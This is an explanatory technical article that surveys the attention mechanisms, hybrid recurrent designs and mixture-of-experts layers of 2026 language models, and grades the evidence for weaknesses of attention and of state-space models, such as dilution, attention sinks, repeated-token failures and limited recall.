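Other changes limit what a token can attend to. In 60 of the 70 layers of MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a token attends only to a sliding window of 128 tokens, so the cache for those layers stops growing after a short paragraph or two. Information from further back can reach the token only through the ten full-attention layers, or over several layers, moving at most one window's length in each.

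Sparse attention chooses tokens by content instead of distance. In DeepSeek's version, a small learned indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the layer computes ordinary attention over the highest-scoring ones. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* give the limit in Kimi K3.1 Pro as 2,048 tokens per query, which is about 0.2% of a million-token text. The other tokens stay in the cache, and the indexer can choose them at the next step, but they contribute nothing to that layer at the current step. In full attention, softmax gives every token at least a tiny weight.

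DeepSeek-V4 also shortens the cache by making one entry stand for several tokens. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes the arrangement in the smaller V4-Flash. Of the 41 layers that can reach the whole text, 21 select the top 512 entries, and 20 read a cache with one entry for every 128 tokens, so a million tokens take up about 8,000 entries. A small sliding window keeps the most recent tokens in full detail.

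DeepSeek-AI reports that for a million-token text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per new token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. V4.1-Flash reduces the cache further by sharing entries between layers and storing numbers in four bits. The part of its cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, about a three-hundredth of Granite's. The drawback is that the model works from a compressed record of distant text, whereas a 2017-style transformer would keep the keys and values of each word.

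The feed-forward network has also changed, and in most of the largest models it is now a mixture of experts. Each such layer in DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 experts, of which a token uses six, plus a shared expert that every token uses. As a result, the model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, about 3%, for any one token. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same general pattern in DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, although these models differ in details such as whether they include a shared expert.

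A few developers have also changed how the layers connect. In Kimi K3, a layer can use the outputs of several earlier layers, combined with learned weights. Raschka says this adds about 4% to the cost of training. GLM-5.4 runs its middle 28 layers twice.

### What closed laboratories disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the parameters or layer counts of their flagship models, so the evidence about these models is indirect. In late 2025, Raschka listed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 4 as transformers but gave no details about their layers. The T in GPT stands for "transformer", but OpenAI could keep the name after changing the design.

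The open-weight models from the same companies are better evidence. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Google's Gemma 4 both mix sliding-window and full attention. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has 50 sliding-window layers and 10 with full attention. These models show what the companies' researchers know how to build, but not necessarily what they use in their largest products. A company might choose a conventional design for an open model so that it runs on software people already have. Raschka's gallery has no open-weight model from Anthropic, so it doesn't offer even this evidence for that company.

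It is safe to infer that the closed models use some attention, because every model in the table does, including those whose developers worked hardest to reduce it. But it is mostly a guess that they are pure transformers, with attention in every layer. Long texts are expensive for their developers too, and these companies have the resources to write the special software that recurrent layers need. If a company had replaced three quarters of the attention layers with something like Gated DeltaNet, a user couldn't easily tell from the answers.

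### How a hybrid works

Moonshot AI released Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters, in October 2025. Kimi K3 is essentially Kimi Linear scaled up to 2.8 trillion parameters. Both models repeat a pattern of three Kimi Delta Attention layers followed by one full-attention layer. In K3, every fourth layer through layer 92 uses full attention, as does the last layer, 93, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*.

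Each head of a Kimi Delta Attention layer has a memory matrix $S$ that associates keys with values. For every new token, with key $k_t$ and value $v_t$, the layer first lets the old memory fade and then corrects it:

$$\bar S_t = S_{t-1} D_t, \qquad S_t = \bar S_t + \beta_t\,(v_t - \bar S_t k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

$D_t$ is a diagonal matrix of decay factors between 0 and 1. The product $\bar S_t k_t$ is the value the decayed memory returns for the new key. The layer subtracts this from the actual value and writes a fraction $\beta_t$ of the difference into memory. It then uses a query to read from the updated memory.

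Suppose the memory is a single row, (3, 5), and the decay factors are 1 and 0.5. Decay turns it into (3, 2.5). The new token has the key (1, 0) and the value 7. The memory returns 3 for this key, which is 4 too low, so with $\beta_t = 0.5$ the layer adds 2 to the first number, giving (5, 2.5). The new token leaves the second number unchanged because the second entry of its key is 0.

Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen's hybrids, makes the same kind of correction but with one decay factor for the whole memory. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Kimi Delta Attention's separate factors let it forget some features quickly while preserving others. If all the factors are equal, the two methods are the same.

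The memory for one head is a 128-by-128 matrix, or 16,384 numbers. Ordinary attention with heads of that size stores 256 numbers per token, so the matrix takes up as much space as the keys and values of 64 tokens. Raschka says this limited memory is why Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next, an earlier Qwen hybrid, still use full attention in every fourth layer.

The ratio is often three to one, but it varies. Nemotron 3 Ultra has four Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer, and the largest Ling 3.0 model, with 560 billion parameters, has seven Kimi Delta Attention layers for each attention layer. Some hybrids use arrangements other than alternating layers. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) lists Zamba, which reuses one attention module at several depths, and Hymba, which runs attention heads and state-space heads side by side in the same layer.

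Moonshot reported that Kimi Linear has a 75% smaller cache than a model with full attention and generates text up to six times faster. The cache is 75% smaller because three quarters of the layers have no growing cache. Moonshot also reported better results on long-text and reasoning benchmarks than with latent attention in every layer. It ran these comparisons itself, on a model about a sixtieth the size of K3.

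Kimi K3 is good evidence that a hybrid design can compete with the best open transformers at a much larger scale. When it came out, no other open-weight model was close to it in the ranking that codepointer cites in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. But its success is only weak evidence that the recurrent layers improved its answers, because K3 also had far more parameters than its rivals and has no all-attention version trained on the same data.

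### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, tried a hybrid earlier and gave it up. Its MiniMax-01 models used lightning attention, a form of linear attention. Because lightning attention was poor at retrieving details, MiniMax put full attention in every eighth layer. MiniMax-M1, a 456-billion-parameter model released in June 2025, also used lightning attention. But M2, released later that year, used full attention in every layer.

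According to Raschka's summary of MiniMax's explanation, linear attention seemed to work with regular prompts but had poor accuracy in reasoning and multi-turn conversations. That is a serious objection because AI agents spend most of their time on these tasks. An agent might work through hundreds of steps, and losing a detail early can spoil everything that follows. A developer who tests a hybrid only on short questions could also miss the problem.

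The fault may have been in lightning attention and not in hybrids generally. Fichtl and colleagues classify lightning attention as a method whose forgetting doesn't depend on the data. Kimi Delta Attention computes its decay factors from the text and corrects what is already in memory, so it may avoid some of these failures. Ling 2.6, from April 2026, had 70 lightning layers and 10 attention layers, but its developers switched to Kimi Delta Attention for Ling 3.0 a few months later. A direct test would be to retrain MiniMax's model with only the recurrent layers changed. Without one, it's hard to separate the effect of the layer from the effects of training data and numerical precision.

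MiniMax soon moved away from full attention. Raschka's gallery shows full attention in all 62 layers of M2.5 and M2.7, but in only 3 of the 60 layers of M3, released in June 2026. The other 57 use sparse attention, as do all 60 layers of M3's successor from October. Sparse attention still needs a growing cache, so MiniMax has not returned to a fixed-size memory.

IBM may also have moved away from state-space hybrids. Raschka grouped Granite 4.0 with the hybrids in 2025, but the 30-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 uses attention in every layer. However, Granite 4.0 also included models without state-space layers, so IBM may have made this choice for one model size without giving up on hybrids.

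### Text diffusion

Text-diffusion models seem like a more radical departure, because they don't write from left to right. A typical one starts with an answer of only masked tokens. It predicts the missing tokens, fills in some of them, and repeats this until none are left. Raschka gives the example of a 2,000-token answer produced in 64 rounds instead of 2,000 steps, although each round processes the whole answer rather than one new token.

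Most text-diffusion models are still transformers. LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, uses the architecture of Llama 3 without the mask that hides later tokens. It learns to restore randomly masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. Text-diffusion models therefore differ from other language models in how they learn and write, but not much in how they move information between positions.

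### How much variety is there?

In early September 2026, Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counted the designs of 101 models in the gallery. Fifteen had linear-attention layers such as Gated DeltaNet or Kimi Delta Attention, and seven had Mamba or similar recurrent layers, together about 22% of the total. Only xLSTM 7B had no attention at all, and it is far smaller than the leading models.

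These numbers describe the models in the gallery, not the models people use most. The gallery goes back to GPT-2, so it understates the share of hybrids among new releases. It also counts some designs more than once under different names. For example, Ornith 1.5 has the same layer layout as a Qwen3.6 model, and Soofi S uses the Nemotron 3 Nano architecture, retrained on other data.

Competing companies also borrow each other's components. DeepSeek's sparse attention, sometimes modified, appears in GLM-5.4, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral's trillion-parameter model and Tencent's Hy4. Kimi Delta Attention appears in GLM-5.3-Flash, Ling 3.0 and Upstage's Solar Open 2. Any basic flaw in choosing 2,048 tokens at a time could affect all the models that do so, hybrid or not.

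The leading open models differ in how much attention they use and how much text each token can reach, but all of them use attention. Granite 4.1 has full attention in all 64 layers, while in Nemotron 3 Ultra, four in five of the layers that connect positions are recurrent.

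## Which weaknesses come from attention itself?

A weakness in attention could affect every leading open model of 2026. Among the many problems researchers have blamed on attention, only dilution and heavy use of computing resources follow directly from its formula and disappear without it. The others depend partly on how developers train the model, or also occur in models without attention.

### Dilution in long texts

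Because softmax weights add up to 1, every extra token takes some weight away from the rest. Suppose one token in a text of $n$ tokens is relevant to the current query. Its score is higher than the others by $\Delta$, and the other $n-1$ scores are equal. Its weight is then

$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1}.$$

With a lead of $\Delta = 5$, the relevant token gets about 13% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, but only 0.15% among 100,000. To get half the weight, it would need a lead of 6.9 among 1,000 tokens and 11.5 among 100,000.

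Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that no fixed transformer can keep increasing this lead forever. A model has a finite vocabulary, so only finitely many different vectors can enter the first layer. Each layer then applies continuous functions with fixed weights or takes averages, so the vectors stay within a bounded region however long the text is. The scores are therefore bounded too. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by $\delta$, no token in a text of $n$ tokens can get more than $e^{\delta}/n$ of the weight, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. The proof assumes that each token attends to the whole text, so it doesn't apply to a layer that attends only to a short window or to a few selected tokens.

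Whether this matters at realistic lengths depends on $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues measured it in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across the attention heads and averaged 5.69. A head with the average spread can give one token at most 7% of its weight in that file. The head with the widest spread could give one token 72% of its weight even among a million, if all the others had the lowest possible score. In Gemma 7B the widest spread was 32.74, which is enough for a head to stay sharp on any text in use today. These are best cases, because real texts contain many tokens that score almost as high as the relevant one. Still, they suggest that some heads in a trained model can stay sharp at very long lengths, even though most don't.

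Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 89.7% on sets of 128, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Larger sets also contain more items close to the maximum, so dilution probably doesn't explain the whole decline. As a partial remedy, they sharpened the softmax whenever a head's weights were too spread out, but this raised accuracy on the largest sets only to 14.0%. The remedy worked better when they fine-tuned Gemma 2B with it, helping on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks.

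*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) had already traced a similar effect through a whole network. Changing one earlier token in a text of length $n$ changes the output at the last position by at most a constant divided by $n$. This is a problem for tasks in which every token matters, such as deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Changing any bit changes the correct answer, but when the string is long enough, a transformer must make nearly the same prediction in both cases, so its probabilities approach those of a random guess. An LSTM can keep the answer so far in its state and flip it at every 1, so the first bit affects the answer as much as the last.

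Hahn's proof applies only to inputs that are "long enough". If the scores stay between −5 and 5, the constant in the proof is more than $10^{297}$ for a network with 32 layers, so the guarantee doesn't cover any text that could exist. Real networks are surely far less sensitive than this worst case and could fail on much shorter inputs, but the proof doesn't establish at what length. Hahn points out that for any maximum length, someone could build a transformer that solves the task perfectly. He also proved that transformers fail at the task with hard attention, in which a head attends only to its highest-scoring token. Hard attention has no dilution, so sharper weights wouldn't be enough, and part of the problem comes from the limits on sequential computation that transformers share with state-space models.

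Many current models reduce dilution as a side effect of saving computation. With Kimi K3.1 Pro's limit of 2,048 tokens per query, a token with a lead of 5 gets at least 6.8% of the weight, even in a text of a million tokens, compared with 0.015% under full attention. In a 128-token sliding window, it would get 54%. But if the selection step misses the relevant token, that token gets no weight. Veličković and colleagues also mention multiplying all the scores by $\log n$. The relevant token's weight then becomes $n^{\Delta}/(n^{\Delta}+n-1)$, which stays above one half for any lead of at least 1.

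A state-space model escapes dilution because its weights don't have to add up to a fixed total. Sieber and colleagues write attention in a recurrent form that helps to show the difference. Let $Z_t$ be the sum of the exponentiated scores of the first $t$ tokens for some query. Adding token $t$ multiplies the contribution of everything before it by $Z_{t-1}/Z_t$, which is always less than 1 because even an irrelevant token has a positive exponentiated score. Mamba, by contrast, can keep nearly all of its old state when it reads a filler word, so an irrelevant token can have almost no effect on what the state already holds.

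### Why the first token gets so much weight

The fixed total also causes a problem when a head has nothing useful to read, because its weights must still add up to 1. Trained transformers often put the spare weight on the first token, whose value then contributes little to the output. This pattern is called an attention sink. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews the view that a sink lets a head do nothing, but also cites recent work arguing that the first token carries some general information about the text.

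*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how sinks form in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention does the same thing to it in every text. This steers its vector in a particular direction, and an early feed-forward network then amplifies a few of the vector's numbers into the thousands. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks if attention and feed-forward parts are counted separately, the amplification happens in the fourth block, and a block near the end cancels the large numbers. More than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produce these large activations when they come first, but they rarely do so in other positions.

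Before each attention layer, the model normalizes every vector to a standard length. If one number in a vector is much larger than the rest, this shrinks the others to almost zero. For example, (1000, 1, 1, 1) becomes about (2, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002), and (1000, 3, −2, 1) becomes almost the same vector. The first token's vector follows this pattern, so its key is nearly the same whatever the word is. An attention head can learn queries that match this key when no other token is relevant.

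This account leaves open whether sinks need the large activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that they do, and that softmax isn't the real cause. In its experiments, sinks appeared only after the layer where the activations jump, and an intervention at that layer made the sinks much weaker but didn't eliminate them. Sun and colleagues tested the question more directly by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one thing at a time. In their results, lower perplexity is better.

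| Change to the model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function of each number instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head that depends on the current token's vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| A gate on each head that is the same for every token | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
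| Training only on predictions after the first 1,024 tokens | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The second and third changes nearly removed the large activations but kept the sinks, so sinks don't depend on them. A gate that responds to the current token removed most of the sinks and large activations, probably because it gives a head another way to add little to the output. The last change, training without short contexts, led to far fewer sinks, even though the model's largest activations were ten times larger than before. Sun and colleagues conclude that heads use sinks to ignore distant text when only nearby words matter. Because of softmax, a head needs somewhere to put spare weight, but the gates and the training texts determine how often a model uses a sink for this.

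Gates don't always work this well. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that a gate halved the largest activations but changed the attention weight on the first token by no more than the normal variation between training runs. It also cites a published test in which a gate after the value projection cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received about 30% of the attention. Attention residuals, which let a layer draw on the outputs of several earlier layers, cut the largest activations by 60% without reducing the sink. A developer's claim to have fixed either the large activations or the sink is therefore not evidence about the other.

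### When sinks cause trouble

A sink is harmless in ordinary use and may even help, but it becomes a problem when software changes the conditions the model was trained under. Suppose a head puts 90% of its weight on the first token, and a server deletes that token from the cache to save memory. Softmax then scales up the remaining weights by a factor of ten, and a head that should add almost nothing adds a lot. Xiao and colleagues showed in 2024 that sinks matter for fluent output, and methods for trimming the cache now often keep the first few tokens.

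The large activations make it harder to compress a model. If a chip stores a vector in 8 bits with evenly spaced values, and the largest number is 3,818, the steps are about 30 apart, so a typical activation near 1 rounds to zero. Engineers avoid this by keeping the outliers at higher precision or spreading them over several numbers before rounding. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that it would be simpler to train a model without outliers, since this didn't make its predictions worse.

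Hybrid models still produce these large activations. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) compares Gated DeltaNet models without full attention, hybrids with one full-attention layer for every 24, 12, 6 or 3 recurrent layers, and a model with full attention throughout. On an eight-token example, the hybrids with the fewest full-attention layers had isolated spikes just before those layers. In hybrids with more full-attention layers, the spikes merged into the long plateau typical of a transformer. The spikes occurred mainly at the first token and the first period. This is fairly good evidence that full attention produces the large activations, although one short example can't show how much they vary between texts.

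Attraction to the first token also occurs without attention. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) found it in Falcon-Mamba-7B, even though Mamba's weights can be negative, unlike softmax weights. Concentration on the first token increased with depth and dominated in later layers.

Nguyen and colleagues also offer an explanation. The first token depends only on itself, while all later tokens depend partly on it. They prove that, in an idealized Mamba with very many layers, almost any starting arrangement of the tokens ends with all of them pointing in the first token's direction or its exact opposite. The proof assumes that all parts of the state share one step size and that every layer has the same parameters, though they extend the result to layers that differ. If the explanation is right, the first token is special partly because transformers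 and Mamba both process text in one direction. The explanation doesn't imply that Mamba would break if the first token were missing, which is the practical worry with transformers.

### Repeating a word

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues reported that when ChatGPT was asked to repeat a single word many times, it sometimes drifted after a while into unrelated text, including passages memorized from its training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) connects this failure to attention sinks.

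Early layers detect the first token because it can attend only to itself. A word in a long run of copies is in nearly the same situation, because almost everything it can attend to is identical to it. The attention weights add up to 1, so averaging many identical values gives the same result as a single value. If ten other tokens come before the run and all scores are equal, those ten get only about 1% of the weight after 1,000 copies. Yona and colleagues prove that as the run gets longer, the vector at its last copy converges to the one the model would compute if that word were the whole text.

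The model then treats the copies as first tokens. In the four models examined, a few neurons that normally amplify the first token also amplified the copies, which drew attention away from the rest of the text. Switching off these neurons reduced the large activations, so the neurons cause them. The effect appeared after a few hundred repetitions in the original Llama and a few thousand in Llama 3.

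Yona and colleagues' remedy is to hold the responsible neuron at its normal level for every token after the first. This changed scores by less than two points in the three models they tested on benchmarks. Filtering out repeated words would be a weaker defense, because they found that some sequences of different words activate the same neurons. Repeating some words doesn't cause the failure, and nobody has fully explained why the model produces training data when it fails. None of these experiments covers the gated or sparse-attention models of 2026, which may behave differently.

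A state-space layer doesn't necessarily have the same problem, because it adds contributions instead of averaging them. Suppose the state starts at 0, and each copy of a repeated word multiplies it by 0.9 and adds 1. The state is 1 after one copy and approaches 10 over a long run, so a long run and a single word produce different states. Normalization could hide some of this difference in a real model. All the models in Yona and colleagues' experiments used attention, so it's unknown whether Mamba fails at this task for some other reason.

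### When different texts become indistinguishable

Averaging can also erase the difference between two texts, an effect called representational collapse. Barbero and colleagues analyzed such losses of information in *Transformers Need Glasses!* (2024), and Yona and colleagues' proof uses the same model of a transformer. If the vector at the end of a run approaches a fixed limit as the run gets longer, then the vectors for runs that differ by one copy must also approach each other. In the example with ten other tokens, the weight of those tokens falls from 10/1,010 after 1,000 copies to 10/1,011 after 1,001, a difference of about 0.00001. Many models compute in bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant digits, so rounding can erase the difference. The model then can't reliably count the copies, however well its later layers work.

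Like the dilution argument, this one depends on bounded scores. A head that strongly prefers the earlier tokens can delay the collapse. Yona and colleagues' result covers every position encoding that is bounded and acts only on queries and keys, including the rotary encoding used in most current models.

State-space models also collapse on long runs of one token, and the collapse can be worse than in attention. After 100 copies, a recurrent layer that keeps 90% of its state at each step retains only 0.003% of the earlier text, whereas the attention head in the example still gives the ten earlier tokens 9% of its weight. After 1,000 copies, another copy barely changes the recurrent layer's state. Such runs are rare in ordinary prose but occur in tables and data files.

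### Long texts and neglected middles

A transformer can do badly on texts longer than those it was trained on, partly because of dilution and partly because of how it encodes position. With rotary positions, for example, a pair of numbers might turn by 0.0001 radians per token. In training texts of 4,000 tokens, the angle between two tokens never exceeds 0.4 radians. At a distance of 40,000 tokens it is 4 radians, more than half a turn. The head was not trained on scores computed from such angles, so its learned weights may not work at that distance, even though the mask and the softmax work at any length.

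Developers deal with this mainly by training on longer texts. According to Fichtl and colleagues, MiniMax-01, a hybrid, was trained on contexts of up to a million tokens and accepts up to four million in use. Attention layers without position encoding, as in Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K3, have no position angles that could be unfamiliar, but there can still be more competing tokens than in training. The trained length is therefore a limit of particular models, which developers can raise. It can also limit a model without attention, since the model's state may reach values it never reached in training.

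Even within the trained length, models may use some parts of a text better than others. Liu and colleagues' *Lost in the Middle* (2023) made this problem widely known when it found that language models retrieved less from the middle of a long context than from its beginning or end. Sun and colleagues repeat the explanation that attention sinks cause this by taking attention away from the middle, but they didn't test it.

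*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* gives evidence against sinks being the main cause of uneven reading. It compared two softmax models at 768 tokens. The model that had the weaker sink, meaning it put less weight on the first token, relied more heavily on the end of its context. This was a small comparison at a short length, so it doesn't rule out a connection in larger models, but it shows that a model with a low weight on the first token can still read unevenly.

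It's also hard to tell how much of the problem remains in the models of 2026. Several developers advertise windows of a million tokens, but a model that accepts a text that long may not read all of it equally well. The same paper recommends checking a model's sink weight, its largest activations and how evenly it reads the context before choosing it for long documents, but adds that none of these numbers is available for the models with the longest windows. The results from 2023 describe models that developers have since replaced, and shouldn't be used to judge current ones without new measurements. State-space models are also biased toward recent text, so uneven reading by itself doesn't show that attention is the cause.

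### Cost, and who can run it up

The quadratic computation and growing cache of full attention follow directly from the operation, and a pure state-space model avoids both.

Granite 4.1, which has full attention in every layer, needs 512 MiB of cache for a 2,048-token conversation and 32 GiB for a text of the maximum length. One user with a maximum-length text therefore takes up as much cache memory as 64 users with short conversations. That text also requires about 4,096 (64²) times as many comparisons between tokens as one short conversation.

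Anyone who can submit long texts can therefore use up a server's capacity with relatively few requests, on purpose or by accident. A short request can also use a lot of capacity if it leads to a long answer, because every generated token adds to the cache. This threatens the availability of the service for other users, not the accuracy of the answers. Providers can limit the damage by capping the length of requests and answers, or by charging more for long ones. A state-space model is less exposed, but it can still be overloaded because processing each token takes time.

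Current designs have greatly reduced the computation attention needs, but most reduce it by a constant factor and don't change how it grows with text length. For example, doubling a long text still quadruples the number of comparisons in Kimi K3's full-attention layers, and the indexer in DeepSeek's sparse attention still has to score the earlier tokens. Fichtl and colleagues therefore class hybrids with full-attention layers as quadratic. They put Samba and Griffin, which combine recurrent layers with short-range attention, in a class where computation grows more slowly.

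### Grading the evidence

In the table, "proven" means the weakness follows mathematically from the operation, though sometimes only for very long texts. "Controlled" means someone changed one part of a model and measured the effect. "Observed" means the failure has appeared in transformers, but no fair comparison has shown that attention causes it.

| Weakness | Evidence | Does a model without attention escape it? | Repair so far |
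|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Proven for long enough texts | Yes | Short windows and sparse selection limit it |
| Attention sinks | Controlled, between transformers | Not entirely: Mamba also concentrates on the first token | Some gates nearly remove them |
| Very large activations | Controlled, between transformers | Probably: in hybrids, they appear just before full-attention layers | Gates or different normalization |
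| Repeated-token failure | Convergence proven, failure observed | Escapes this mechanism, but untested | A patch for a few older models |
| Representational collapse on long runs | Proven | No | No general repair |
| Failure beyond the trained length | Observed | Not necessarily | Training on longer texts |
| Neglect of the middle | Observed | Unclear, and state-space models favor recent text | Too few current measurements |
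| Quadratic computation and growing cache | Proven for full attention | Yes | Much cheaper, but still growing with length |

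## What weaknesses do state-space models and hybrids have of their own?

A pure state-space model has a fixed-size memory, which limits how much of a text it can keep, and it can't retrieve anything it has dropped. A hybrid can still look up details through its attention layers, but this makes it depend heavily on a small part of the network.

### How much fits in a fixed state

Suppose a model reads a text of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$ tokens, and then has to repeat it. Once the text ends, all the model has left of it is the hidden state. A state of $b$ bits has at most $2^b$ settings, so the model can give at most $2^b$ different answers, but there are $D^L$ possible texts. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turn this into a limit on copying a random text:

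$$P(\text{correct copy}) \le \frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

For example, a state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a random token carries 15.6 bits, so the state has room for 2,050 tokens. If the text is one token longer than that, the model can correctly copy at most about one text in 42,000. More parameters or computation wouldn't help, because the limit depends only on the memory the model carries from the text to the answer.

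Current models have much larger states than this. One Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid has a state of 1.05 MiB, which could in principle hold about 560,000 random tokens, and ordinary text is easier to compress. So the counting argument doesn't explain why a recurrent model would fail to copy a single page. More likely, the model hasn't learned to store the page in a form that it can read back.

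The limit doesn't apply to transformers. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a transformer with only two layers can copy very long texts by finding the last few tokens of its answer in the original and outputting whatever came next. This method fails when the same run of tokens occurs twice with different continuations. Jelassi and colleagues tested whether trained transformers do something similar by planting repeated runs in the texts. Accuracy hardly changed with repeats of up to four tokens but fell with repeats of five or more, so the transformer was probably matching about five tokens at a time.

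### Copying and looking things up

Jelassi and colleagues then trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. In another test, the models learned to copy strings of up to 50 tokens perfectly and then had to copy longer ones. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 tokens, while the transformers' declined gradually. The transformers' results depended heavily on the type of position encoding, and one version was still almost perfect at 1,000 tokens.

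Mamba did much better on one lookup task when the query came before the text. The model was given a string and a few tokens from it, and had to output what followed those tokens in the string. When the string came first, Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training, because it would have had to store everything. When the tokens came first, Mamba could ignore whatever didn't match, and it was perfect even on longer strings. It beat two of the transformer versions on this task. It therefore helps to put the question before the document when using a state-space model, but only if the user already knows the question.

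The same gap showed up in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with its matched transformers, the Pythia family. The models had to look up a number in a made-up phone book after seeing two examples. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba (2.8 billion). On a reading-comprehension test, the two 2.8-billion-parameter models were about equal on short paragraphs, but Mamba got worse faster as the paragraphs grew.

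Mamba generally predicted text slightly better than a Pythia of the same size, as measured by perplexity. The larger Mamba models also had enough bits in their states to hold the passages they failed to copy. Shuffling the words of a passage made copying harder for both families, but especially for Mamba. The largest Mamba model copied no shuffled 300-token passages correctly, which suggests that it had relied on the predictability of normal text to fill in what it hadn't stored.

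### Recall in ordinary text

Ordinary text requires a lot of recall, as do unusual tasks like copying a phone book. If an article mentions Tim Rice and later says "Tim", the model can predict "Rice" by remembering the earlier mention. To measure how much this matters, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 models on the same data, some with attention and some with gated convolutions, which mix earlier tokens using filters that stay the same for every text. They counted RWKV, the recurrent network, in the second group.

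They then singled out tokens that completed a pair seen earlier in the text, leaving out pairs that were common in the training data. These made up 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap between the two groups. At about 360 million parameters, the transformer's perplexity on these tokens was 1.98 and RWKV's was 3.82, which means the transformer typically gave the right token a probability of about one half and RWKV about one quarter. On all other tokens RWKV was slightly better, with a perplexity of 10.51 compared with the transformer's 10.62.

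Making gated-convolution models larger didn't solve their problem with recall. One with 1.4 billion parameters was still worse at it than a transformer with 70 million. Earlier tests hadn't revealed this weakness because they required models to recall only one item per text, always at the same place, from a small vocabulary. In real text, a model has to recall many items at varying distances.

These results don't apply directly to Mamba, which Arora and colleagues didn't include in their main comparison. They traced the weakness to filters that stay fixed regardless of the text. Mamba's matrices adapt to the text, but the phone book experiments show that adapting isn't enough to match attention. Arora and colleagues also found that adding a content-dependent operation to fewer than 10% of the layers let a convolutional model outperform the transformer, which is an early argument for hybrids.

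### A bias toward recent text

Mamba multiplies each part of its state by a number between 0 and 1 at every token. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, prove that the influence of token $s$ on the output at token $t$ must therefore shrink exponentially with distance:

$$\left|\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s}\right| = O\!\left(e^{-\kappa (t-s)}\right)$$

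The rate $\kappa$ depends on the largest of these multipliers. If the largest is 0.99, 37% of the old state remains after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. If it is 0.9999, 90% remains after 1,000 tokens. So although the decay is inevitable, it matters at a given length only if the learned multipliers are far enough below 1.

Wang and colleagues measured this influence in Mamba models of several sizes and found that it decays exponentially with distance, both before and during training. Because the decay is present before training, the bias must come at least partly from the design and its starting values, not just from the next word's usual dependence on recent ones.

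They also hid a false statement in a long document and asked models to retrieve it. Mistral-7B, a transformer, did about equally well wherever the statement was, while Codestral-Mamba did better when it was near the end. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one with Pythia, because Codestral-Mamba is a coding model and the two models were trained differently.

Recency bias also affects where in an input tampering does the most damage. Wang and colleagues trained models to classify small images, which the models read as a sequence of 1,024 pixels before giving an answer. Noise in the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, little better than guessing among ten classes, while noise in the first 32 cut it only to 65.8%. The transformer was more sensitive to noise at the beginning, which cut its accuracy from 58.0% to 44.7%, than to noise at the end, which cut it to 53.5%.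 Not all state-space models are as sensitive as Mamba to noise at the end. The accuracy of H3, an earlier one, fell only from 65.4% to 56.9%.

### What newer designs have improved

Adding layers helps a state-space model use distant text, but Wang and colleagues found that the benefit levels off. Each layer blends a token with earlier ones, so after many layers the tokens become hard to tell apart. They propose fixing one channel's multiplier at 1, so that its stored information never fades, and another's at 0, so that it never blends in earlier tokens. They report that this improved recall of distant items in a synthetic test and that adding layers then brought further gains. Their theorem assumes multipliers below 1, so it doesn't apply to the channel fixed at 1, but that channel can still hold only a fixed amount of information.

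Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention use their state better because they correct old values, but the counting argument applies to any fixed-size state, however the model updates it. Mamba-3 improves on general benchmarks but still trails the transformer at retrieval.

State-space models also have strengths with long inputs. Sieber and colleagues note that they clearly outperform attention on the Long Range Arena, a set of long-sequence tests. Recurrent models can also be better at tracking one changing value through a long text. These models have the most trouble when they must process a text before it is clear which details will matter.

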